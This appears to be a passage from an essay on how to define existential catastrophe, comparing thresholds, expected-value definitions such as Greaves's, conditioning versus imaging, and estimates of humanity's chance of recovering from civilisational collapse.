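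A very demanding benchmark may also classify too many futures as catastrophes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes the view, called "no easy eutopia", that without serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. If that is right, humanity could avoid every recognisable disaster, spread through space and still get only a small fraction of the best future's value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, distinguishes avoiding near-term catastrophe from making good futures better. If falling far short of the best possible future is itself an existential catastrophe, much of the work of making good futures better would also count as preventing existential catastrophe.

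### How large the loss must be

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He includes nearly complete losses, such as a permanent collapse that leaves some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery. He writes that in every existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The two halves of this description suggest different thresholds, since a 60% loss would remove the greater part of our potential but leave quite a lot.

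Aird worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and proposes the wording "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential". He calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

The threshold came into dispute after Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of failures in AI safety, and 44 replied. The forum user Linch asked whether this meant a relative or an absolute loss. A future 99.9% as good as the best possible one is excellent in relative terms, but if the value of the best future is astronomically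 large, the missing 0.1% is enormous in absolute terms.

Bensinger had meant a loss relative to what humanity could reach. He wrote that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, because it is such a small part of the total, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. Linch replied that some longtermists might regard getting 90% of the possible value as basically a win. Bensinger agreed that it would be a win, but thought it would also be an existential catastrophe.

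Aird thought this usage differed from Ord's. He guessed that most people understand "drastically" to mean that at most about 10% of the value remains. Bensinger replied that it would be odd not to call losing 40% of the future's value an existential catastrophe. In his experience, it was more often useful to distinguish losing 40% from losing 0.4% than to distinguish losing 90% from losing 40%. But he conceded that Bostrom's scheme seems closer to Ord's view, since a flawed realization achieves only "a small fraction of what could have been achieved".

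Aird makes the stronger argument about what Bostrom and Ord meant, but that doesn't settle whether their threshold is the most useful one. Aird himself was not sure that losses above 90% deserve more attention than smaller ones. Greaves thinks the threshold should stay vague because the concept is vague, and would accept either 90% or 50%.

The choice of threshold matters for the farming society if the benchmark is the plateau. A 90% loss is enough for Bensinger and for anyone who sets the threshold at 50%, but it falls exactly on a 90% threshold, so a small change in the value of a farmer's life would change the answer. If the benchmark is the settlement of space, the answer for both the farming society and the plateau is the same under every proposed threshold. The threshold then matters mainly for futures in which humanity settles space but does only moderately well there. Bensinger similarly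 left the survey wording vague because many of the AI catastrophes in question would destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%.

In replies to Linch's *How would you define "existential risk?"* (2021), two people questioned whether the definition should use a fraction. One of them, William Kiely, argued that it feels wrong to say an existential catastrophe has happened if the future will still be astronomically good, however far it falls short of the best one. He suggested an absolute threshold instead, which he admitted was arbitrary. Under his proposal, a future cannot contain an existential catastrophe if it is worth more than 10^30 units, where one unit is roughly the value of a year in the life of one of the billion happiest people in 2020.

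Under this rule, settling space but using it inefficiently would not count as an existential catastrophe, but the plateau would. A population of ten billion lasting a billion years would have 10^19 years of life in total, so even if everyone were as happy as the people in Kiely's example, the plateau would fall short by a factor of a hundred billion. Kiely accepts results of this kind and mentions never leaving the solar system as a future that could count as an existential catastrophe.

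Zach Stein-Perlman preferred to drop the category of existential catastrophe and speak only of losses of expected value. He pointed out that after one existential catastrophe, a later event can destroy all the remaining value even though little is left. In the case of the regime and the supervolcano, the eruption destroys all the remaining value, so it would count as an existential catastrophe under any test based on the fraction of remaining value lost, even though the regime had already destroyed nearly all the value.

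### What "potential" means

Aird thought that few people's estimates of existential risk would change much if the threshold moved from 75% to 99%. He considered it more important to settle what "potential" is. Ord chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves examines three ways to define this.

On the most literal reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom, so on this reading extinction itself might not reduce humanity's potential.

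Counting only realistic possibilities brings in probabilities, because whether a possibility is realistic depends on how probable it is. It also fails to deal with the dictatorship. A 1% chance of overthrow is small but realistic, so the best possible future is just as good after the takeover as before it. Greaves thinks a small chance of escape should not stop such a takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

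Another option is to define potential as expected value. The takeover then cuts humanity's potential from 100 units to 1, given the values assigned to the dictatorship earlier.

Ord also considers measuring potential by the expected value of the future *if humanity acts as well as it can*. This is close to the everyday meaning of "potential", since a gifted student who never works still has potential. But Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. In the dictatorship, for example, the rulers are part of humanity, and the best thing they could do is give up power. If we assume that they will, the future is worth about 100 again, and the takeover has destroyed almost no potential.

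The same contrast applies to the plateau. If its people could resume progress but almost certainly never will, the best possible future is as good as ever, and so is the future in which they act as well as they can, but the expected value is low. On the "acts as well as it can" reading, the farming society loses potential only if the farmers could not rebuild industry even if they made the best possible choices, for example because they lacked an essential resource.

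Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, so defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential is equivalent in theory to defining it as a loss of expected value.

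## Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord replaced "potential" with "expected value" because of a case they call Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent and drastic destruction of potential, and it is unclear whether this takeover qualifies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it would be strange to exclude it, because people who worry about existential catastrophe want to prevent this kind of event. But they also find it awkward to include it, because if humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They trace the difficulty to the fact that "potential isn't binary", since the regime reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

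Expected value can fall by any amount, so the paper defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. This definition needs probabilities, but so does Bostrom's once someone asks which futures are still open. "Value" means whatever we care about, so people's judgments about what counts as an existential catastrophe will depend on their values. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its two authors accepted that defining existential catastrophe as extinction has the advantage of avoiding this dependence.

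### Greaves's definition

Greaves refines the proposal. Her preferred definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys much of the expected value of humanity's future. Leaving permanence aside for now, applying the definition means comparing three quantities:

- EV: the expected value of the future, given the evaluator's present evidence.
- EV(C): the expected value of the future on the supposition that the event C happens.
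- EV(X): the expected value of the future on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly.

The event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

The event must reduce expected value by more than a fraction, α, of the amount that immediate extinction would. Greaves would accept either of the thresholds already mentioned, 90% or 50%, for α. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post from January 2026, uses a threshold similar to the higher one, counting a lock-in as an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than 10% of the value.

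The dictatorship easily meets this test. On the earlier figures, where a flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99%. Immediate extinction, if also worth 0, would have caused a loss of 100%. With these values, a 90% threshold includes every regime that humanity has less than a 10% chance of escaping, and a 50% threshold includes every regime that is more likely to last than to fall.

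The loss can also exceed 100%. If life under the regime is bad enough to make that future worth −50, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−50) = −48.5. The takeover then reduces expected value by 148.5, about one and a half times as much as extinction would.

We need a zero point to say what fraction of a value is lost, and painless extinction serves as that point. Suppose someone adds 900 to every figure, so that the flourishing future is worth 1,000, extinction 900, and the world after the takeover 901. The futures themselves haven't changed, but the drop from 1,000 to 901 looks like a loss of only 9.9%. Measured against extinction, the loss is still 99 out of 100. Measuring against extinction also cancels out any value that does not depend on humanity, such as the happiness of aliens we never meet, which is the same whether or not humanity goes extinct.

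Expected value can depend almost entirely on a very unlikely outcome. Suppose humanity has a one in a billion chance of settling space and reaching Bostrom's lower bound of 10^32 biological lives, and will otherwise live on the plateau, with 10^17 lives. If all lives are worth the same, the chance of settling space contributes 10^23 lives to the expected value, a million times as much as the plateau does. An event that removed this chance would destroy 99.9999% of the expected value, even though humanity was almost certain to end up on the plateau.

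A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper doubted that an event of this kind should be called a catastrophe. Someone replied that Bostrom has in mind exactly this situation, where a small chance of colonising the galaxy carries much of the expected value. Greaves's definition does not settle the dispute, because she lets people who reject expected value as a guide to decisions use whatever measure they prefer instead. Someone who ignores one-in-a-billion chances could apply the same inequality and conclude that almost nothing had been lost.

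### What follows and what could be expected

The expected-value definition classifies an event by what people could expect to follow from it. One could instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves considers this definition reasonable too. Soon after the takeover in the dictatorship case, people using it could say only that there was about a 99% chance that an existential catastrophe had happened. If the regime fell forty years later and humanity recovered, they would conclude that the takeover had not been one. Preventing such takeovers would still reduce existential risk, because risk depends on probabilities under either definition.

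The definition has an odd result in Greaves's road-crossing case. It counts helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe because doing so eventually led to a permanent totalitarian regime. Greaves thinks this could be the right answer, but she also looks for ways to avoid that conclusion.

One response is that the help *caused* a catastrophe but wasn't one itself, because nothing terrible was part of the event. This fits how we talk about ordinary disasters. The Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because we count the deaths it caused as part of "the tsunami". But the same rule would exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, such as premature extinction or a permanent takeover, because most of what humanity loses in them is spread over the whole future. The immediate deaths and suffering, however large, are a small part of the loss.

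Another option is to count a loss only if it follows predictably from the event, which excludes the road case. But if predictability matters, it is simpler to use expected value from the start. Beforehand, helping the stranger was as likely to prevent a dictatorship as to cause one, so it barely changed the expected value of the future.

### Learning about a catastrophe

To calculate EV(C), we have to suppose that C happens and adjust the probabilities of everything else. There are two standard ways to do this. *Conditioning* treats C as something we have learned, whereas *imaging* treats it as something that has been brought about.

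In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with an expensive watch. People who learn that they own a Rolex have evidence that they are rich, because typically only rich people buy one, so conditioning on owning the watch raises the probability of being rich. But buying a Rolex makes people poorer, so imaging on owning it lowers that probability.

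Conditioning and imaging also calculate probabilities differently. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, repeat an example from the philosopher David Lewis with three possible worlds, each with a probability of one third. An event happens in the first two worlds but not in the third. Conditioning on the event eliminates the third world and keeps the other two in proportion, so each now has a probability of one half. Imaging moves the third world's probability to whichever of the other two resembles it most. If that is the second world, the first stays at one third and the second rises to two thirds. Greaves uses a version in which the third world's probability can be split among several worlds, according to the chance that each would have come about if the event had happened.

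She shows why the choice matters with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. If everyone else then finds out, is the discovery an existential catastrophe, or only evidence that one has already happened?

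Suppose that before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 20% probability that the regime is permanent and an 80% probability that it will fall. The future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it falls, so the expected value is 80. If we condition on the discovery, the probability that the regime is permanent rises to nearly 100% and the expected value falls to nearly 0. By this method, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe.

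Imaging means taking each possibility separately and working out what would follow if people found compelling evidence that the regime is permanent. If the regime is permanent, it stays permanent. If it is not, the evidence is misleading and the regime still falls, provided that despair does not weaken the resistance. The probabilities remain 20% and 80% and the expected value remains 80, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Greaves prefers this answer, though not strongly. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste money on preventing it, because there is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

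Greaves takes imaging from the debate about Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, partly because people who take one box end up richer. The discovery in Secret lock-in resembles taking one box because it is evidence of something it does not cause.

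The takeover itself is harder to classify than the discovery. Suppose that, on the evidence available beforehand, such a regime had a 20% chance of being permanent. If the event C is "a dictatorship takes over", the expected loss is about 20%, which is too small for either threshold. The loss is total if C is "a dictatorship takes over and is permanent". Greaves wants the takeover to count even if the public never has any evidence that the regime is permanent, so C has to include the permanence.

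### Objective chances

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid treating bad news as a catastrophe in another way, by specifying that the probabilities are objective. In the discussion of their paper, a commenter worried that discovering a comet on course for Earth would count as an existential catastrophe, because the expected value of the future would fall sharply at that moment. Another pointed out that this seemed to imply the absurd advice to keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. One of the authors replied that objective probabilities rule this out. If the comet is already on its way, the chance of disaster is high whether or not anyone has detected it.

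It is unclear what an objective probability is. When asked to explain, the same author suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed, but not perfectly. Greaves considers using the chances in our best theories, but finds that the most fundamental theory may not help. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1, so no event ever changes the expected value.

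The chances would therefore have to come from a coarser description of the world, the kind that gives a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads. President Kennedy used such a description when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels and may assign different chances to the same event. Someone would have to choose a level, or accept that an event can be an existential catastrophe at one level and not at another. Mainly for this reason, Greaves prefers to use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, though she is unsure which approach is better.

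### Catastrophes that repeat or reverse

Suppose the regime in Example B eventually closes off humanity's last chance of escape. Expected value, which had already fallen from 100 to 1, now falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this history contains two existential catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the expected value that remained. The number of catastrophes is therefore a poor measure of how much humanity has lost, since the first cost 99 units and the second only 1. But the people living under the regime have good reason to treat the second as a catastrophe, because the 1% chance of escape is all they have left to protect.

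If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 1 to about 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn that often ends a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one an "existential hope". Greaves suggests that the gain in expected value should be at least comparable to the expected value humanity's future already had. An escape after a takeover easily meets that condition, with a gain of about 99 against a prior value of 1. The concept also resolves the puzzle in Example B, because the takeover was a catastrophe given what people could expect at the time, and the escape was a later event that reversed it.

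The same concept applies to events that don't reverse anything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future, and say that the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and lists the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future examples.

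The same work can both prevent a catastrophe and promote a eucatastrophe. If a project has even odds of producing a future worth 100 or a future worth 0, the expected value is 50. Success would double that value and failure would eliminate it, so improving the odds both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if success is already 95% likely, the expected value is 95. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would add only 5, far too little for a eucatastrophe. Greaves notes that the two outcomes also differ if the good one is an event and the bad one is only its absence, since a failure to act is not naturally an event.

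A crisis can also be an existential catastrophe and then a eucatastrophe without hurting anybody. Suppose that a nuclear war would destroy the whole value of the future, and that a standoff raises its objective chance from almost nothing to 60%. The standoff itself destroys 60% of the expected value, enough for an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. If it then ends peacefully, expected value rises from 40% to about 100% of its original level, which is a eucatastrophe. Many people would prefer to say that a catastrophe nearly happened. They could if they used the higher threshold, but a 95% chance of war would raise the same difficulty.

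### Adding permanence

Neither Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition nor the inequality requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves tests this omission with an admittedly unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people during the twenty-first century, who all live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

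With enough victims, even temporary suffering would reduce the expected value of the future as much as extinction would. But people study existential risk because of more realistic worries about events that would lower the value of the future for as long as humanity could have lasted. Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her preferred definition to focus attention on those events. She presents this as a trade-off, because each added condition makes a definition more informative about the cases that matter in practice but also more complicated and less widely applicable.

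"Permanent" can be read in two ways. If we measure the total value of everything from the 2020s onwards, the loss is permanent because the torture always counts towards that total. If we instead measure, at each later date, the value of the future from then on, the loss disappears after 2200. Greaves needs the second reading to exclude the sadist.

Even that reading could bring back the difficulty in Example B. If the regime falls after two centuries, the future from then on is as good as ever, and the takeover seems not to have caused a permanent loss. To still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, we have to judge permanence, like value, by what people could expect. At the time of the takeover, the regime had a 99% chance of lasting, so the expected value of the future from any later date onward was far lower. In the sadist's case, by contrast, people could expect things to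 return to normal after 2200.

### Whose evidence, and which benchmark

Because Greaves relies on evidence, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging it and when. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree about life under the regime and agree that a takeover would leave a 1% chance of a flourishing future. They disagree only about the chance of that future without a takeover, which the optimist puts at 100% and the pessimist at 5%. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and the alternative is worth 0, the takeover lowers the optimist's expected value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99%. It lowers the pessimist's from 5 to 1, a loss of 80%, so at the 90% threshold the pessimist must deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

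A similar problem arises when the event is in the past. Suppose a permanent regime took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023, the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened does not change the expected value, and the inequality seems to imply that it was not a catastrophe. Greaves replies that we should use the evidence from before the takeover when we ask whether it was one. She adds that theories of scientific evidence face a parallel puzzle about how facts scientists already know can support a new theory, and she expects that an answer to one puzzle will work for the other.

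Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives related reasons for caution about defining existential catastrophe by expected value. Such a definition requires a view about how good the future currently looks, which is hard to estimate. Carlsmith also notes that discovering the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Imaging solves that problem, since a measurement does not make the universe smaller. It does not settle another question Carlsmith raises, whether to use the probabilities people have now or the ones they would reach after, say, six months of thought.

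The inequality also relies on premature extinction being enormously bad, which some theories of value deny. If extinction would lose very little value, so would many of the events that count as existential catastrophes. If extinction would be an improvement, the inequality no longer separates catastrophes from trivial events. Suppose someone values humanity's future at −10 and extinction at 0. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × (−10 − 0) = −9. An event that makes no difference loses 0, which is more than −9, so even a trivial harm such as a stubbed toe could qualify as an existential catastrophe.

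People with such views need a different benchmark. Greaves suggests that those who would welcome extinction for the sake of other animals could count only the intrinsic value of human lives, and set the benchmark at how much of that value immediate extinction would destroy. People who have other reasons to doubt that extinction would be bad would probably need yet another benchmark, which Greaves does not specify.

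## Collapse and the chance of recovery

By stipulation, the farming society never regains its industry, so anyone who compares it with the settlement of space has to say that humanity has lost nearly everything. But people who live through a collapse can't know whether the loss will be permanent. If their descendants have steam engines again a thousand years later, the collapse was terrible but may have left most of humanity's future intact. Under a definition based on expected value, such as Greaves's, whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how likely recovery is.

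### A formula for the loss

Suppose that humanity's future had an expected value of 1 before the collapse, and that extinction would be worth 0. Three quantities then determine how much the collapse costs:

- r: the chance that civilisation recovers.
- q: the share of the original value that a recovered civilisation reaches.
- s: the share that an unrecovered one keeps.

The expected value after the collapse is rq + (1 − r)s, so the share lost is

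1 − rq − (1 − r)s

In the simplest case, a recovered civilisation does as well as ours would have done (q = 1) and an unrecovered one is worth nothing (s = 0). The loss is then 1 − r, as in the earlier calculation for Parfit's 99% war. If the chance of recovery is 90%, the loss is 10% of the future's value, which is below both of the thresholds that Greaves would accept. If the chance is 40%, the loss is 60%, which is above the 50% threshold but below the 90% one.

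s matters only if the benchmark is modest. If the benchmark is the plateau, the farming society keeps about a tenth of the value, so with r at 40% the loss falls from 60% to 54%. If it is the settlement of space, s is close enough to zero to ignore. q can matter a great deal. If recovery is 90% likely but a recovered civilisation reaches only half of the original value, the loss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, so the collapse passes the 50% threshold even though recovery is likely.

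Estimates of r are hard to compare because writers mean different things by "recovery". *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* finds the word used for regaining industry, present technology, or a space programme that could settle other worlds. Choosing a later milestone lowers r and raises q. Suppose that survivors have a 90% chance of regaining industry and then an 80% chance of regaining present technology, after which their prospects are as good as ours. Then r is 90% and q is 80% if recovery means regaining industry, but r is 72% and q is 100% if it means regaining present technology. The product is 72% either way, so a high estimate of r is reassuring only if the milestone is late enough.

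### Why a collapse might last for ever

Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps one that followed a global nuclear war. A plausible story of collapse without recovery therefore needs a reason why they would not. Human technology is now between the minimum that people need to survive and technological maturity, and Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely it is to stay there. In his view, humanity sooner or later either reaches maturity or falls into a deeper collapse and perhaps extinction.

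This argument is very strong over a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Suppose that in each century the farmers had only a one in a million chance of starting an industrial revolution that lasted. The chance that they never did so would be (1 − 10^-6)^(10^7), or about one in 22,000. For failure to be as likely as success, the chance per century would have to be about one in fourteen million.

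The farmers would also have to avoid extinction for the full billion years. At the upper limit on the natural extinction rate mentioned earlier, one in 870,000 a year, half of all such societies would be extinct within about 600,000 years. The true rate may be far lower, but it would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion a year for the farmers to have an even chance of lasting that long. A realistic collapse without recovery would therefore probably end in extinction much sooner than the test case, and even the narrow definition could count that extinction as premature.

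These calculations assume that the chance of recovery is the same in every century. A permanent obstacle would break that assumption. If industry cannot restart without cheap coal and none is left, even a million more centuries may not bring recovery. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already suggested that humanity might be unable to recover if it had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, needs an even more peculiar explanation. Bostrom argues that its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to strike each time people had rebuilt to a certain level, whatever they had learned from their predecessors. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending the pattern, for better or worse, its chance of lasting fifty cycles would be about 0.5%. Resource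 depletion makes lasting recovery harder with every cycle, so a civilisation that kept collapsing for long enough would probably end up in the farming society or extinct.

### Survivors

In a 2020 EA Forum post, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered whether humanity would survive catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population. She thought extinction within a generation was unlikely in all three cases, though less unlikely in the worst case. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people.

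Rodriguez's reasoning relies on the number of separate groups. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. If the same people live in eight groups of a million, with the same 99% chance each, the chance of extinction is 92%, but she finds it implausible that groups so large would be so fragile.

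The calculation treats each group's fate as independent, but a nuclear winter would hit many groups at once. Rodriguez accepts that this could make the calculation too optimistic, though she replies that no disaster is likely to be equally bad everywhere. A nuclear winter might ruin farming across the Northern Hemisphere and spare parts of the Southern. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she rejects the idea that a decade of bad harvests would starve every survivor.

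Survivors would also need to know how to live without shops and power stations. The Franklin expedition's more than one hundred well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects leftover supplies to give others between a year and a decade to learn. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* also finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone. If these disasters nearly always leave survivors, whether they count as existential catastrophes depends largely on what the survivors can rebuild.

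Past collapses are only a partial guide to whether humanity would recover from a global one. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024), a comment on a theory about why civilisations burn out, argues that the fall of cities such as Angkor and Babylon was local, and that neighbouring or later societies reorganised what remained. Angkor's religion and architectural knowledge, for example, passed into the Thai kingdoms. These cases suggest that people can adapt, but the survivors of a global collapse would have no intact neighbour to inherit from or trade with.

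### Knowledge, fuel and climate

Rodriguez addressed recovery itself in a long draft written in 2019 and 2020 and published on the EA Forum in 2022. She warned readers that parts of it were probably wrong and that she had since become more pessimistic. The draft relies heavily on Dartnell, who argues that most of the techniques survivors would need are achievable for people who know they are possible. With seeds from seed vaults, manure, crop rotation and simple iron tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for smithing, chemistry and other work.

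Much of this knowledge would survive in print. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare and where books could last for centuries. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the most important printed works and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because the libraries of university towns would probably survive anyway.

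Books do not preserve everything. After the Romans, people largely stopped building in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. On the Torres Islands in the Pacific, people lost the skill of making seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Small populations are especially prone to such losses, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and there are few exceptional pupils to make up for it. Rodriguez expects survivors to lose many unwritten skills at first and regain them as their numbers grow.

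Fuel is a more serious worry, since Britain industrialised on coal that was easy to reach. Rodriguez points out that some coal is still easy to reach. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States, which extracts coal near the surface, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and forests can supply more of it. She concludes that there is probably enough energy to industrialise once more, or a few times, but that there might not be after many collapses.

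Scrap metal would help early on, since melting down a car is easier than smelting ore. But *fruit picking as an existential risk*, a forum essay from about 2025, suggests that much of the metal in today's cities could corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. Recycling loses metal too. If each round loses 5% and there is a round every ten years, about half the metal is gone after 130 years. A civilisation that takes two thousand years to rebuild might therefore have very little of the rich stock of materials that would be available in the first few generations.

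Climate may matter most. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. If a warm, stable climate made this possible, survivors need such a climate to last. Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of the risk of extreme warming. Temperatures could stay high for hundreds of thousands of years, and farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers. Ord, arguing against the idea that runaway climate change is an existential risk, writes that after 20°C of warming many coasts and some highlands would still never become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. People could therefore survive somewhere, but those areas alone are a poor base for an industrial revolution.

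### How long it took the first time

*Homo sapiens* existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years before industrialising, but most of that time passed in climates that may have ruled out farming. Later stages of development went faster. Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to trace populations over the past 30,000 years. Most of the declines they found lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more frequent declines recovered faster, which suggests that a civilisation with little experience of decline may recover more slowly. Wand and Hoyer (2024) compared 23 historical regions and found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple to complex. If establishing farming takes another 2,000 years and industrialising takes 500, a return from hunting and gathering would take about 5,000 years under good conditions.

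Industrialising is the step with the least evidence, because it happened independently only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, came close and were unlucky. Others think that Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. The lack of a second case proves little about how likely industrialisation is, because goods and ideas travelled so widely by the eighteenth century that no later industrial revolution could have been independent of the first.

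Rodriguez handled this uncertainty by treating the arrival of the right conditions as a random event with a constant chance per year. If Britain's timing was about average, industry would follow farming after roughly 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and there was only a one in ten chance of industry arriving that early, the average wait rises to 90,000 years.

She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go. Multiplying the figures gives a total of about 3 to 90:

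| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Dividing the waiting times by these factors gives 100 to 3,700 years on the average view of Britain and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the lucky view.

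The last step is to estimate the chance that something natural would kill everyone before recovery. Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99% if the natural extinction rate is one in 870,000 a year. A higher rate of one in 14,000 a year, based only on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, gives between 32% and 99%. The bottom of that range looks too high, since compounding a one in 14,000 risk over the full 33,000 years leaves a chance of only about 9%. But one in 14,000 is the most cautious limit the evidence allows, and the one in 870,000 estimate uses the much longer record of the genus *Homo*.

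The estimate depends heavily on institutions and values, which account for most of the speed-up and which Rodriguez calls the most speculative part. Without them, the slowest recovery takes about 165,000 years instead of 33,000, but the chance of surviving that long at the lower extinction rate is still about 83%.

A deeper weakness is that the method measures only the chance of dying out while waiting. It assumes that industry would return if people waited long enough, which someone worried about coal or climate denies. If there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that nobody can ever overcome, r cannot exceed 80%, however quickly the survivors would recover without it. Rodriguez's 97% is best read as the chance of recovery given that recovery is possible.

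MacAskill's estimates allow for such an obstacle. *fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes the end notes to his *What We Owe the Future*, which put the chance of recovery from an extreme catastrophe at 95% or more with current natural resources and below 90% if humanity has used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. These are personal judgements, which MacAskill's book supports partly by pointing out that most of the world industrialised less than two hundred years after Britain did. This suggests that farming societies can usually industrialise when they have the knowledge. With q = 1 and s = 0, his figures imply a loss of at most 5% now and more than 10% once the easily accessible fuel is gone.

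Other writers take a similar view without giving a number. In a philosophy thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) reports that most scholars who have considered the question think a small group could at least partly rebuild civilisation, given enough time. Rozendal's examples include Bostrom and a 2019 paper by Baum and colleagues. Partly rebuilding civilisation could mean regaining cities and writing but never industry, which roughly describes the farming society.

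If r is as high as these estimates suggest and q is close to 1, a collapse is a global catastrophe but falls far short of Greaves's thresholds. The farming society would still be an existential catastrophe, but most collapses would not lead to it.

### The second attempt

The estimates so far give little information about q. A rebuilt civilisation would again acquire the means to destroy itself, and would have to survive until it had spread far enough beyond Earth to be safe. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that longtermists have neglected this stage, apparently because they assume that humanity can do again what it has done once.

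The essay argues that each civilisation uses up the easiest fuels, ores and soils, so the next one develops more slowly and spends longer in the dangerous period. It compares civilisation to people who live off the fruit of a very tall tree, picking the low branches first and building longer ladders as they go. If they ever lose the ladders, the next people have to start again with the low branches already bare.

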